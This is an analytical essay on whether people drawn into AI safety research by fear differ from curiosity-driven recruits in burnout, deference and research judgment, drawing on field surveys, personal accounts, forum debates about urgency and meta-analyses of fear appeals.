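# Whether fear-motivated recruits make good AI safety researchers

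## Fear, urgency and curiosity as reasons to enter AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Some people enter the field because they dread what advanced AI may do, others because they find the research problems interesting, and many for both reasons. Those who recruit for the field disagree about how much the reason matters. Critics say that people motivated by dread burn out, borrow their opinions from prominent figures and judge research badly. Defenders say that urgency keeps people in work they might otherwise leave.

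The technical side of the field is broad. In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to discuss its priorities, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work into four areas: assessing how likely and severe a harm is, building systems that meet a safe specification, monitoring systems already in use, and preparing society for failures. Much of this work has nothing to do with human extinction, so a person can do AI safety research for years without a view on it. One of the priorities, for example, is to filter child abuse material out of the data companies use to train models.

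The case for treating AI safety as a calling usually rests on the risk of catastrophe. In *AI safety technical research*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours argues that future systems may pursue aims their makers did not intend and strip humanity of its influence over the world. It calls this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. It estimates that only about 300 people were working on the technical side of the problem in 2022.

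Nobody can say with authority how probable such an outcome is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates risks that have already done documented harm from risks that remain uncertain but could be severe. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. A student choosing a career faces much the same dilemma. Insiders share estimates of p(doom), their shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that no scientific method yields the number, and that some people mean extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. So a recruit has no settled figure on which to base either calm or fear.

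Donors deliberately built many of the established routes into AI safety. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine, describes students who went to high school summer camps with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by reasoning where money and careers do the most good, and who then joined the movement's clubs at university. Anchorage Daily News, in *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), reported that one foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had put nearly half a billion dollars into a pipeline of talent, including a fellowship that paid student leaders up to $80,000 a year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that people who came through such programmes found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

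Between the club and the job, people usually do a course and a fellowship, which is a paid, mentored research placement of a few months. People in the field call all this organised recruiting and training field-building. 80,000 Hours, in *Building the field of AI safety*, counts a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. It also reports that BlueDot Impact, a course provider with a staff of seven, has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now hold full-time AI safety jobs. Together, the two counts would mean that most of the field came through a single provider, which seems unlikely, so they are probably based on different definitions of an AI safety job.

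AI safety research jobs are roughly divided between empirical work, which involves experiments on current systems, and theoretical work, which involves mathematical reasoning about future ones. 80,000 Hours lists contributing to a hugely important problem as the career's first advantage and "intellectually challenging and interesting work" as its second, so its page appeals to both worried and curious people.

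### Four things that go by the name of fear

Arguments about fear in AI safety tend to confuse a frightening pitch, a frightened recruit, a frightened employee and a high estimate of the risk. A few hypothetical people show how one of these can occur without the others.

People can enter AI safety research after hearing a frightening pitch without ever feeling afraid. For example, a student group might put up a poster saying that AI may kill everyone on campus within twenty years. A mathematics student finds the poster silly, but goes to the talk because a friend is going and gets hooked on the question of how a neural network stores a fact. She is a curiosity-driven recruit, someone who entered mainly out of interest in the research problems.

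Some pitches lead with catastrophe. In the discussion around *Simplify EA pitches to "Holy shit, x-risk"*, a post on effective altruism's own forum, one participant argues that a problem with a 1% chance of causing extinction in a lifetime and fewer than 500 people working on it is reason enough to act. Another replies that a recruit also needs grounds to think that some plan will reduce that risk. Although the post's title is alarming, this exchange is about odds and plans, and a reader could follow it without feeling afraid.

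A fear-motivated recruit is someone who enters AI safety research mainly because they dread a catastrophe. An example is a biology student who reads a scenario in which AI systems seize power, sleeps badly for a month, and applies for a fellowship because doing nothing feels unbearable. The term describes only his motive at entry, and he may feel differently in five years.

People can also become afraid after they enter the field. An engineer joins a safety team because she likes the puzzles. Several years and several alarming model releases later, she works out of dread, opening her laptop at midnight because she cannot bear to stop. The biology student, meanwhile, may have lost his dread in his second year and become absorbed in his experiments.

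Finally, a person can believe the risk is high without being afraid. A theorist might put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 40%, say so when asked, go home at six and sleep well. Urgency, the belief that there is little time to act, is also something people can hold with or without dread.

The distinction limits what each kind of evidence can show. A survey of p(doom) figures cannot distinguish the theorist from the biology student. An experiment on frightening articles tests the effect of material like the poster, which the mathematics student ignored. A critic who cites exhausted researchers as an argument against catastrophe-first recruiting may be describing people like the engineer, whom no poster recruited. To connect her exhaustion to the pitch, the critic would have to show that the pitch caused dread and that the dread drew her in and lasted.

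### What each side claims

Four claims are in dispute.

- Fear-motivated recruits burn out more. Burnout here means lasting exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness caused by work. Critics writing on the field's online forums argue that work done in fear is unpleasant, so that people do less of it and wear out sooner, whereas interest feeds itself.
- They defer more, which is to say that they adopt a conclusion because of who holds it, without assessing the reasons. *Fear and collective efficacy under abstract risk* makes the case that people who see an extreme threat, and no clear way of affecting it, may slide into excessive deference or avoidance.
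- They have worse research judgment, the skill of choosing problems and methods and of knowing when to abandon them. The forum critics argue that a frightened researcher who hits a snag will look for ways to explain it away, and may retreat to an easier, imaginary version of the problem.
- Urgency sustains commitment. The nearest thing to a published defence comes from 80,000 Hours, which argues that genuine belief in the mission helps people keep up hard work whose results they may never see.

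Each of these arguments is weaker than it first appears. The passage on belief in the mission is about people who run courses and events, not researchers, and doesn't mention fear. According to the argument about deference, the same pressures sometimes push people towards stewardship instead. Deference also has another possible explanation. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes reading group members who go along with the text or the discussion leader without thinking the arguments through, and attributes this to how organisers run the groups. That explanation doesn't involve dread, so it would apply to calm students too.

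The claims can also all be true at once. Someone might stay in the field for ten years because time seems short, be exhausted for eight of them, and pick poor problems throughout. A defender who shows that people with a sense of urgency stay has therefore not shown that they judge research well, and a critic can't infer from their exhaustion that they leave.

### Why the two kinds of recruit are hard to compare

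Comparing how fear-motivated and curiosity-driven recruits perform could mislead, because different kinds of people may end up in each group. People who were anxious before they heard of AI safety may respond more strongly to frightening messages, and may also burn out more easily in any job. Suppose, with invented figures, that anxious people burn out at a rate of 40% wherever they work and everyone else at 20%, and that dread of AI adds nothing. If 70% of fear-motivated recruits are anxious people, but only 30% of curiosity-driven recruits are, the burnout rates would be 34% and 26%. A survey would find a gap of eight percentage points even though fear of AI caused none of it.

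A fellowship director can use the eight-point gap as it stands to predict which applicants will last, but a frightened applicant can't use it to tell whether his fear will harm him, because the gap comes from temperament rather than from fear itself.

The pitch also shapes the groups by driving people away. 80,000 Hours suggests that the most capable listeners may be the easiest to discourage, since they have high standards and good alternatives. If an apocalyptic talk puts off careful people, those who remain will look like poor judges of research even if fear has not impaired anyone's judgement. 80,000 Hours thinks one bad impression rarely puts someone off for good, but concedes that people who never join are hard to survey, so there is little evidence for this.

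Recruits with different motives also differ in other ways. A recruit from a campus club is likely to be younger than one who comes from a machine learning doctorate, with less training and perhaps no permanent job, and any of these differences could affect exhaustion or deference. Some of the most curious researchers may also be missing from a comparison. 80,000 Hours notes that plenty of relevant academic work, such as research into why neural networks behave as they do, has no safety label, so a survey of "AI safety researchers" will miss many of the people doing it.

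People often have mixed motives and simplify them in hindsight. Someone who entered the field at twenty, equally out of dread and curiosity, may at twenty-six remember only the motive that suits the person he has become. The surrounding culture may also influence the answer. One person whom *34th Street* interviewed about effective altruism says that following feelings is an unreliable way to do good. A recruit raised on that principle has some reason to report that an argument persuaded him and to leave out his fear. The few existing surveys of what brought people in do not solve this problem. For example, a 70-person survey mentioned in the discussion of *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* asked about attitudes to arguments for AI risk, which would not capture dread as a motive.

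The most serious problem for the comparison is that people who quit drop out of surveys. In another invented example, 40 of 100 fear-motivated recruits burn out and 30 of those leave, while 20 of 100 curiosity-driven recruits burn out and 5 of those leave. A survey of people still in the field would then find burnout in 10 of the 70 remaining fear-motivated recruits, or 14%, and in 15 of the 95 remaining curiosity-driven ones, or 16%. The fear-motivated group would look slightly healthier despite having had twice the burnout. Survivorship distorts the case for urgency in the same way. If researchers who have stayed ten years say that urgency kept them going, their answers leave out the equally urgent people who left in year two.

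Even researchers who stay in the field may not answer questions about burnout candidly. *Cyber Exodus* (2026) cites a survey from cybersecurity, another field where people work against threats, in which 60% of practitioners said they were unlikely to report stress or burnout to management. Admitting to burnout there can look like admitting to being unreliable. AI safety workers may be more or less candid. A comparison of fear-motivated and curiosity-motivated researchers would still be valid if both groups under-reported burnout equally, but not if people who think the world is at stake are more ashamed of being tired.

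### The study that would settle it

No study found so far records why people entered AI safety and then follows them over time. Such a study would not be unusual, since medical researchers routinely follow groups of patients this way.

The study would begin by surveying applicants to courses, fellowships and first jobs, before anyone knows who got in. An independent team would keep the answers from selectors, since applicants tell selectors what they think selectors want to hear. The questionnaire would ask separately about dread, interest, how large applicants think the risk is and how much time they think is left to act. It would also record which pitch for AI safety they encountered first. Anxiety, past burnout, age, training and finances could distort the later comparison, so the questionnaire would cover those too.

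The team would then follow up with everyone once a year for at least five years, and would try hardest to reach those who had left. To measure burnout, it could use an established questionnaire such as the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which scores distinct symptoms separately. According to *Cyber Exodus*, a single overall score can hide who is close to leaving. To measure deference, the team could show participants the same argument with and without a famous name attached and see whether their judgments change.

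Research judgment is the hardest quality to score because the field has no agreed standard for it. 80,000 Hours writes that people in the field strongly disagree about which approaches will work, and almost any researcher can find a colleague who thinks their work is useless. Each project would therefore need several judges who favor different approaches and don't know why the researcher entered the field. The judges would have to see abandoned projects as well as published ones, since knowing when to stop is a large part of good judgment. They would also need to judge the work again some years later, when it is clearer what held up. Finally, they would have to compare researchers in similar roles, because a programmer who carries out someone else's design has fewer chances to show judgment than the person who chose the question.

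Sample size is less of an obstacle than it was. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations that 80,000 Hours cites, estimate that about 2,000 research fellows will train in 2026 alone. A study needs a little over 500 people in each group to detect a gap like the one in the invented example, 34% against 26%, with the usual 80% chance of catching a real difference and 5% risk of a false alarm. A survey of 70 people, split evenly, would reliably detect only a gap of about 30 points or more.

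Even this study could not assign people their motives, so some unrecorded difference might still explain the result after recruits were matched on anxiety, age and role. A programme can, however, randomly assign the pitch. It could send half its mailing list an invitation that opens with the risk of extinction and the other half one that opens with an unsolved problem, then track everyone on the list, including those who never apply. That would show fairly clearly how frightening recruitment affects the field. It would show less about fear itself, since the first invitation won't frighten everyone who reads it and some readers of the second will be afraid anyway.

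## What brings people in, and whether the fear lasts

No published survey found so far asked AI safety researchers directly why they entered the field. Several came close, asking people what stood in their way, how likely they thought a catastrophe was, or what their personalities were like. A frightened recruit and a curious one could give the same answer to any of these questions, so it is easy to read a motive into the results that isn't there.

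### Surveys of obstacles and beliefs

In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers enter the field, ran a careers survey asking people what information they were missing, what would help them, and why they might not work on AI safety. It also asked for a "wish list", which it answered item by item in *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses*. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compares what 89 people in industry and 31 in academia said would help. Those in industry were more interested in jobs, internships, fellowships and anything that would look good to an employer. The academics wanted reading lists, overviews and project ideas, and worried less about money.

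One of the people behind the survey said that about half the respondents probably came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The same person recalled, very roughly, that 20% to 70% had asked for help that already existed.

The question about why people might not work on AI safety is the closest to asking about motive, but the answers only show what holds people back. A student too worried to sleep and a student who loves the mathematics might both answer that they have no project to work on.

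The same is true of the data from AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Of the 61 people who answered its organisers' question about next steps, most planned to look for a job, an internship or a fellowship, many meant to keep reading or to start or finish a degree, and only two said they would seek funding. A later study of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, 17 in AI safety jobs and 20 hoping for one, also measured barriers, such as the shortage of mentors and well-paid local jobs.

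Organisers probably ask about obstacles because they can help with those, for example by writing a reading list or finding a mentor. They can't do much about why someone turned up.

The researcher Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 AI researchers outside the safety field about their views on safety. Only 39% had heard of AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. When Gates asked whether they would work on it, some said that it was important and that they would, or that they had already tried. Others felt unqualified or wanted to see more published work first. These people seem to have lacked a way into the field, which a more frightening pitch would not have given them.

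More recent surveys are mostly about beliefs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, some of them safety researchers, about what they believed and which ideas and arguments they knew. A February 2026 survey collected risk estimates from 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, with a median estimate of a 25% chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future before 2100. Also in 2026, the psychology writer and entrepreneur Spencer Greenberg surveyed people working on existential risk and similar causes about the strain of the work, but not about what had led them to it.

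One questionnaire that circulated on the field's forums asked when people had first heard of AI safety, how they had come across it and how worried they were. One reader wanted to take part but gave up, because several compulsory questions had no answer that fitted him and he preferred to send nothing rather than something probably wrong. Any survey of motives would face the same problem. If it made people choose between fear and curiosity, it would lose respondents like him, who think hardest about their answers.

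### What personality scores can show

A 2024 survey by AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, is the one people could most easily mistake for evidence about motive. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a forum post that promised a $40 donation to charity for each eligible respondent. Most were under 30, men outnumbered women by about nine to one, and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. They filled in standard personality and values questionnaires, then rated their agreement with statements about the field on a five-point scale.

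The researchers scored well above the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions such as worry and low mood. This was the largest of the personality differences. Berg and his co-authors suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion, together with caution about risk, may help draw people to AI safety, but they worry that it may also keep researchers from bold work.

Fear may draw people to the field, but the neuroticism scores can't establish that. Neuroticism describes how easily someone becomes upset about anything, including exams and late trains, and a person high in it may still have joined for the puzzles. The general-population scores came from the paper that validated the questionnaire, so they don't show whether alignment researchers worry more than, say, doctoral students in machine learning, who are about as young and live with similar insecurity. The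 respondents also took the test after they had joined. Personality is fairly stable over a lifetime, so the work probably did not create the whole gap, but a few anxious years could have added to it.

In the same data, alignment researchers also scored higher than the public on openness, which includes a taste for new ideas. This was the second-largest difference. If their neuroticism score is evidence that fear draws people into the field, their openness score is equally good evidence that curiosity does.

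The survey by Berg and colleagues also asked people for their own views and then asked them to guess what the rest of the community thought. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they guessed that their colleagues did. They were also more hopeful about making real progress on alignment in time than they thought others were. So at least in 2024, researchers thought their colleagues were gloomier than they really were. An experienced researcher's remark that everyone in the field is terrified may partly reflect this mistake.

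The survey also found a group of very optimistic people among leaders of alignment organisations, who made up 18% of the sample, or about 22 people. The questions were about general temperament, such as whether the respondent is a "glass-half-full" sort of person. Cheerful people may last longer and rise to lead, but optimists may also be more likely to start an organisation. One reader of the results suspected that many of these organisations were small and informal, with junior people in charge. Without earlier scores for the same people, we can't tell whether the optimism came before the leadership role.

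### Motives in people's own words

People rarely name a single motive when they explain themselves. Someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what motivates people who work on AI safety and other existential risks day to day, and offered three possibilities: curiosity about parts of the work, a deep feeling for the consequences, and social rewards such as status or belonging to a group. One person answered 5% internalised consequences, 45% intellectual curiosity and 50% status.

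He said he was half joking, then gave a more careful answer in which his motivation changes from day to day. In general he tells himself that the research matters. On an ordinary day he works because he has already decided to. Every so often his motivation collapses, and then he thinks about what is at stake and about the respected people who tell him the research is important. The motive he gave an interviewer would therefore depend on when he was asked. Even the 5% is not all fear, because the questioner's category of consequences combined a fear of death with a wish for a good future.

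One person in the thread is frightened of a future full of extreme suffering, and supports work against it partly to lower their own chance of suffering that way after death. This is as clear a case of dread as any in the thread, but the person talks about donating and raising awareness, not doing research. Another respondent was about a quarter of the way to being emotionally driven by the thought of AI disasters and wanted to go the rest of the way, because they expected more focus if their feelings matched their considered priorities. So far the responsibility had not felt overwhelming to them. Debates about whether fear motivates too much of the field tend to overlook people like this, who want to feel more about the risk than they do.

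Hope also brings people in. A nonprofit worker who moved into AI safety from global poverty and animal welfare wrote that the earlier work had worn her down because anything she achieved was tiny beside the suffering that remained. AI safety revived a childhood wish to do something enormous. If people got advanced AI right, she thought, it could end poverty, war and disease, so she no longer felt that she was abandoning every other cause. Her reasons also include the possibility that a badly designed AI kills her and everyone she loves, which she treats as further motivation. She was writing to persuade others to feel as she did, which is a reason to be somewhat skeptical of her cheerfulness. But her account mixes the two usual types, since she cares mainly about the stakes, like the fear-motivated recruit, and is working towards something she wants, like the curiosity-driven one.

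### How the feeling changes

The most detailed account of a change over time comes from Luisa Rodriguez, who interviews guests for 80,000 Hours. In June 2026 she recorded a long conversation with Greenberg about the psychological toll of working on existential risk, after speaking to a couple of therapists whose patients mostly do such work. When she first came to believe the risks were real, she felt a high. She felt she had learned something true and important that few people took seriously, and she enjoyed the ideas as much as a good science fiction novel. Greenberg thinks this is common, because people like having special knowledge about the fate of the world and often gain a purpose and a group of friends along with it.

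The therapists said that after the high, some people slide into a chronic, low-grade state of emergency in which they never quite stop watching for threats. They check the news and social media compulsively and feel that they can't slow down. Some later become hopeless, once they see how hard the problem is.

Rodriguez's own later feelings differ somewhat from those of the patients. She says she doesn't compulsively read bad news, though she is drawn to the idea that fear is the correct response to a world in danger. The fear that drives her is mostly of disappointing people and being judged. She traces her guilt to a sense that she might be one of the few people who can make a difference, and admits that she wants others to admire how hard she works. If a survey listed "fear" as a motive, she could honestly tick the box, but an analyst would probably misread her answer as dread of AI.

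Her case is the closest example found so far of someone who came in through interest and became afraid. It is imperfect because she is an interviewer, not a researcher, and at the start she was interested in the importance of the ideas as much as in any technical problem. It does show that someone who starts out excited can become anxious later.

Greenberg offers an explanation of why such a fear can last for years. People normally become less afraid of something the more they encounter it, but a friend of his flies regularly and is as frightened as ever. The friend checks the weather obsessively before each trip, and cancels or travels another way if the forecast looks doubtful. He learns from each safe landing that flying is safe provided he has checked the weather, so he keeps checking. A researcher who reads every post about every new model may similarly come to feel that the reading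 is part of the reason nothing terrible has happened.

Rodriguez raised the objection that flying is safe and advanced AI may not be, and answered that following every development doesn't make anybody safer either. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, a frightening article only reminds its reader of a danger they already knew about. If he is right, a researcher can stop following every development without changing her mind about the risk. But he has no measurements from AI safety workers to support the explanation, and it fits the compulsive reader better than someone like Rodriguez, whose fear has more to do with other people.

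Some respondents to Greenberg's survey, however, reported that their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem, because doing even something small was easier to bear than passive dread. A couple of them complained that the form gave them no way to say that the work had improved their mental health, and one of their biggest troubles had been hopelessness. These respondents are the closest match found so far to the frightened recruit who thrives.

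Greenberg thinks that picking a problem and getting to work may help with fear in the same way that behavioural activation helps with depression. In this treatment, therapists ask patients to list things they normally enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy each one now, do it anyway, and then score the experience. Patients usually enjoy themselves more than they predicted, which breaks the cycle in which low mood leads to withdrawal and withdrawal to lower mood. The comparison is plausible, but depression is a different kind of distress, and a treatment that works for people who have stopped doing things may not suit people who can't stop working.

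Some of the improvement could also come from when people apply. A student's worry about AI might drift between 3 and 9 on a ten-point scale, depending on the news and how well she is sleeping. She applies for a fellowship in a week when it is at 9, because that is when doing nothing feels worst. A year later her score will probably be lower, and it probably would have been even if she had spent the year in unrelated work. Because frightened people tend to apply when they are most frightened, many will later find that the fear has faded, whether or not the work helped. Separating the effect of the work from the effect of timing would require tracking similar applicants who were turned away.

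Some people leave before either of these patterns develops. In summer 2026 the research centre Constellation ran the Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley for AI safety generalists, people who do work such as organising and communication more than research. One resident arrived well connected in the field and fairly sure of making a major life change to work in it. The resident burned out quickly, went back towards a more conventional career, and gave up some AI safety work begun before the programme.

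Another resident, who told this story, thought workload alone did not explain it. The person in it already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and in Berkeley the colleagues at lunch, the housemates and the guests at evening events were all talking about AI. The story shows how quickly a committed person can reverse course, but it is not evidence against fear-based recruiting, because it doesn't show whether dread, ambition or interest brought this person to Berkeley.

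### Whether excitement should take over from fear

A widely read 2023 series on one of the field's forums argued that fear is useful for getting started. It can push someone out of a small town they have outgrown, or through the dull prerequisites of a subject they will come to enjoy. After that, the writer argued, fear becomes a poor guide, and people should gradually replace it with excitement about what they want. He used "fear" broadly, to include shame, guilt, envy and the worry of being a bad person, and said he had found the shift very valuable himself. The series is about life in general, but readers soon applied it to alignment researchers.

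Some readers wanted to keep part of the fear. One thought the best motive for certain problems was a mix of fear, to keep people sober about the danger, and excitement, to keep them going, but that many alignment researchers had far too much fear. Another argued that people should use fear to understand the problem before they let themselves get excited, because he thought excitement without caution was driving companies to race each other to build AI. Someone replied that Google's decision to join the race had sounded as if it came from fear. Stricter advice from the same circles is that people who are cramming AI safety out of stress shouldn't become alignment researchers yet, but should look after themselves first and then perhaps help in some less exposed way.

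The first piece of advice implies that a frightened applicant should come in and change his motive as he goes, while the second implies that he should calm down before he decides. The accounts give the first view some support, since a few people started out hopeless or anxious and felt better once they were working. But their dread gave way to a sense of being able to do something, and none of them mentions becoming excited.

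Rodriguez's story fits badly in a different way, because her excitement came first and the guilt followed. A defender of the 2023 argument could reply that hers was the wrong kind of excitement. The thrill of discovering that the world is in danger and that you might help save it depends on novelty and feeling special, which both wear off, while enjoyment of the daily work might last. That seems fair, but it makes the advice harder to follow, because recruits can hardly tell the two apart in their first month.

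Rodriguez said that if she had a dial for her fear, she would turn it a long way down, but not to zero. This is closer to the mixture of motives that some readers wanted than to replacing fear completely. Greenberg doubts that anyone can swap motives all at once, because people who have always driven themselves with guilt have seen it work and are afraid they would stop without it. He suggests first asking whether there is any reason to do the work apart from the fear, which he accepts there may not be, and then trying other motives on small, low-stakes tasks.

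The idea that fear can get people started in the field has a weak point, which is that a frightened recruit can shift to interest only if the work interests him. The biology student who entered out of dread may find that he loves running experiments, and then the dread can fade without harm. If he finds them tedious, calming down might remove his only reason to stay. If this is right, an applicant's fear would matter less in choosing fellows than whether he has ever enjoyed a piece of research for its own sake, which an interviewer can find out by asking about past projects. The accounts include no test of this, but it is a more specific prediction than the claim that fear is bad, and a programme could easily check it with its own alumni.

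### Who writes about it

The people who write such accounts differ from the people they are meant to represent. Rodriguez has an audience and a job that includes talking about careers in existential risk. Greenberg's book on self-improvement came out the day 80,000 Hours released the interview. The 2023 series and the nonprofit worker's post are both meant to change how readers feel. Writers like these tend to publish after reaching some conclusion, so a typical account includes a problem, a lesson and a recovery. Someone in the middle of a bad year has less to offer readers and less energy to write.

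People who leave quietly write the least about their experience. The resident who returned to a conventional career appears only in a fellow resident's description, which leaves out how it felt. Therapists hear from more of the people who struggle, but only from those who seek help and can get it, so their typical patient will seem more distressed than the typical researcher. Calm people are also missing, because an engineer who took a safety job out of interest, still finds it interesting and works regular hours has no story that anyone would think to publish.

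Status probably also affects who writes publicly about their motives. An established figure can admit to anxiety or vanity with little risk, while a fellow hoping for a permanent job has to consider who might read the post. If such fellows fear the future, and also fear what a hiring manager would think of that, then fear-motivated recruits are the group least likely to describe themselves in public.

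## Whether urgency sustains commitment

Curiosity alone may not keep a researcher in AI safety, because other subjects are interesting too. Someone who came for the puzzles can leave for a more interesting problem, perhaps at a company that pays her more to build the systems she used to study. Someone who thinks time is short has a reason to stay. Few people have made this argument in full, but parts of it appear in replies to writers who recommend calm.

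### The case for urgency

Urgency helps people move into safety work in the first place. Suppose a software engineer believes that governments and AI companies will make the important decisions about AI within ten years. Waiting three years for a promotion would use up almost a third of that time, so she applies for a safety job now. Without that belief, she could keep putting off the move until after the next promotion.

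Urgency helps researchers with the tedious parts of their work. A lot of empirical safety work consists of running the same test on forty versions of a model, or finding out why a script crashed overnight. Interest in neural networks won't keep many people going through the thirtieth version, but believing that someone may rely on the result might. Urgency may also help when an approach fails after two years, because a researcher who was worried about the problem still has a reason to work on it, while one who loved the approach has lost what interested her.

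High stakes can also make work feel meaningful. Rob Bensinger made a similar argument on the forum LessWrong, in reply to Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022). He objected to treating an AI catastrophe as separate from daily life. He wrote that a parent who saves for a child's college fees has the same reason to care whether AI kills the child first, so working on the risk is no more a sacrifice than saving is. He also thinks many people ask too little of themselves and wrongly assume they'll collapse if they try something harder.

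Some readers defended fear itself in response to *From fear to excitement*, the post that opened Richard Ngo's 2023 series on replacing fear with excitement. One argued that fear keeps people alert for long periods and gives them a strong wish not to fail. The same reader thought that a shock can make people stop rationalising and act, and that too much comfort is harmful. In response to the objection that nobody can stay motivated by fear for long, the reader said that humans have lived with danger for 50,000 years, but conceded that they died early and often. Another of the reader's examples was running away from a threat, which takes a few minutes. These examples are good evidence that fear gets people to act, but much weaker evidence that it would keep someone at a desk for ten years.

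### Emergencies that last for years

Salamon has been trying to get people to work on AI risk since about 2008. She wrote her essay because people kept telling her the emergency had led them to put parts of their lives on hold. She doesn't dispute that AI may kill everyone. Her advice depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it.

People can get more done now at the expense of later by skipping meals, sleep, exercise and time with friends, or by running up debts. Salamon writes that staying up all night may be sensible if the deadline is five hours away, but that someone with a year left will probably get more done by going to bed. These tradeoffs have different time limits. For example, people can let the house get messy for longer than they can go without sleep.

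Salamon's second consideration is whether people know which actions will help. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows exactly what to do, and may be right to take a mind-numbing job with long hours. But people who don't know what will help are usually better off keeping their general abilities, because they can't tell which ones they will need. Salamon thinks AI safety researchers are in this second position. She would not have been surprised if the period of greatest risk were two years away or more than thirty, but says her advice depends more on the lack of a good plan than on the dates. So evidence that powerful AI is coming sooner, the usual argument for urgency, would not by itself refute her. A critic would have to show that researchers now know which work will help.

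She also describes a useful kind of alarm. A brush with death sometimes leads people to drop pointless obligations and do what they care about, and learning about AI risk might do the same. To tell a wake-up call from panic, she suggests checking whether someone exercises, keeps a home they would want to live in, and can still take an interest in something new. These signs are a better test of lasting commitment than hours worked, because a person can work long hours for a while in either state.

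Salamon's experience suggests that a sense of urgency can keep people working while making it harder for them to care. In 2009 she told herself that she needed to work hard for only five years, perhaps ten, because so many others would then have joined that she would hardly matter. Thirteen years later she thought she still mattered. In about 2016 she wanted a child but decided to wait, because she thought AI might arrive soon and that she could help. Friends she consulted thought the decision had not harmed her. In hindsight she describes a "bleached out depression" in which she found it hard to care about anything and easy to look as if she were trying. She is one person and may be wrong about the cause, but a survey that counted only who was still in the field would have treated her as evidence that urgency sustains commitment.

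The best reply to her came from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who stressed that he was very unsure of it. He suggested that some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. Such a person might be right to try the 60 hours, even at the risk of burning out and leaving for good, especially if work done now is worth much more than work done later, after more people have joined.

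An invented example shows how much depends on that last condition. Suppose one researcher works 60 hours a week for a year and a half and then quits, while another works 40 hours a week for ten years. If every hour is worth the same, the second contributes more than four times as much. If each year's work is worth half as much as the previous year's, the second is only about 7% ahead. The first contributes more only if the value of work falls even faster. Salamon doubts that it does, because new researchers improve quickly, and she thinks their growing skill roughly offsets the crowding of the field. The calculation assumes that the second researcher can get a job at all, so Shlegeris's other point, about getting hired, still holds for people near the hiring bar.

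Another reader said Salamon's essay had not explained how an hour spent on Egyptology or motorcycle repair could do more good than another hour on AI risk. A third, Ben Pace, pointed out that most people spend their free time seeing friends and watching videos, not building up their abilities. Both objections seem right, though limited. Rest may well protect researchers' ability to work, but the essay doesn't show that hobbies make them better at it.

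Readers also asked how common the damage was. Salamon said she could name five people who had told her, unprompted, that worry about AI or effective altruism had made them lose their serious hobbies or interests, and she guessed at about twenty more. She gave no count of people who had kept theirs. One reader wondered whether a group of people prone to depression would have neglected themselves in any line of work.

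Pace later wrote that the essay had made him notice how much he likes emergencies, because in a fire there is no uncertainty and every move is forced. If other people feel the same, urgency may hold them partly because it spares them from choosing, and that benefit would disappear when the situation became less clear. Religious believers who expected Judgment Day on a given date had a similar motive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, says that they often made poor decisions, even given their own beliefs. He also recalls that Cold War nuclear planners at the RAND Corporation didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. The planners kept coming to work, so people can evidently hold a steady job while believing that disaster is imminent, though perhaps they will have less money in old age.

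### What frightening messages can do

Psychologists have tested for decades whether fear appeals, messages meant to scare people into acting, change what people do. A typical fear appeal describes a danger and recommends a way to avoid it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with a total of about 27,000 participants. In each experiment, one group saw a more frightening message than the other, and researchers compared the groups' attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

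On average, the frightened group ended up 0.29 standard deviations closer than the comparison group to what the message recommended. A random member of the frightened group would be more in line with the advice than a random member of the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect is small but fairly dependable, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals made things worse.

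Frightening messages had about twice as large an effect when they asked people to do something once, such as getting vaccinated, as when they asked for something people had to keep doing, such as exercising (0.43 versus 0.21). People apply for a fellowship once, but they have to keep doing research. If the pattern carries over, a frightening pitch would be better at attracting applicants to a programme than at keeping them in the field five years later. The result doesn't show that fear is useless for long efforts, since 0.21 is still above zero. Repetition may not explain the difference, because messages about vaccines probably differ from messages about exercise in other ways, and no one assigned the two kinds of advice at random.

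The experiments were also very short compared with a career. Of the 244 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues could sort by timing, 194 had their outcomes measured on the same day and only 27 after more than two weeks. The effects in those 27 were no smaller than in the rest, which mildly supports the case for urgency but is little evidence that it would still motivate someone in the third year of a doctorate.

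Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked about twice as well when they assured people that they could carry out the advice, or that the advice would help. Their analysis counted attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour, and found some effect even without the assurance. *Threatening communication*, a stricter analysis, included only experiments that varied the threat and the assurance separately and then measured what people did. Just six qualified, and in those the threat had an effect only when people also had good reason to think they could do something about it. In both analyses, fear was more useful when it came with a credible plan.

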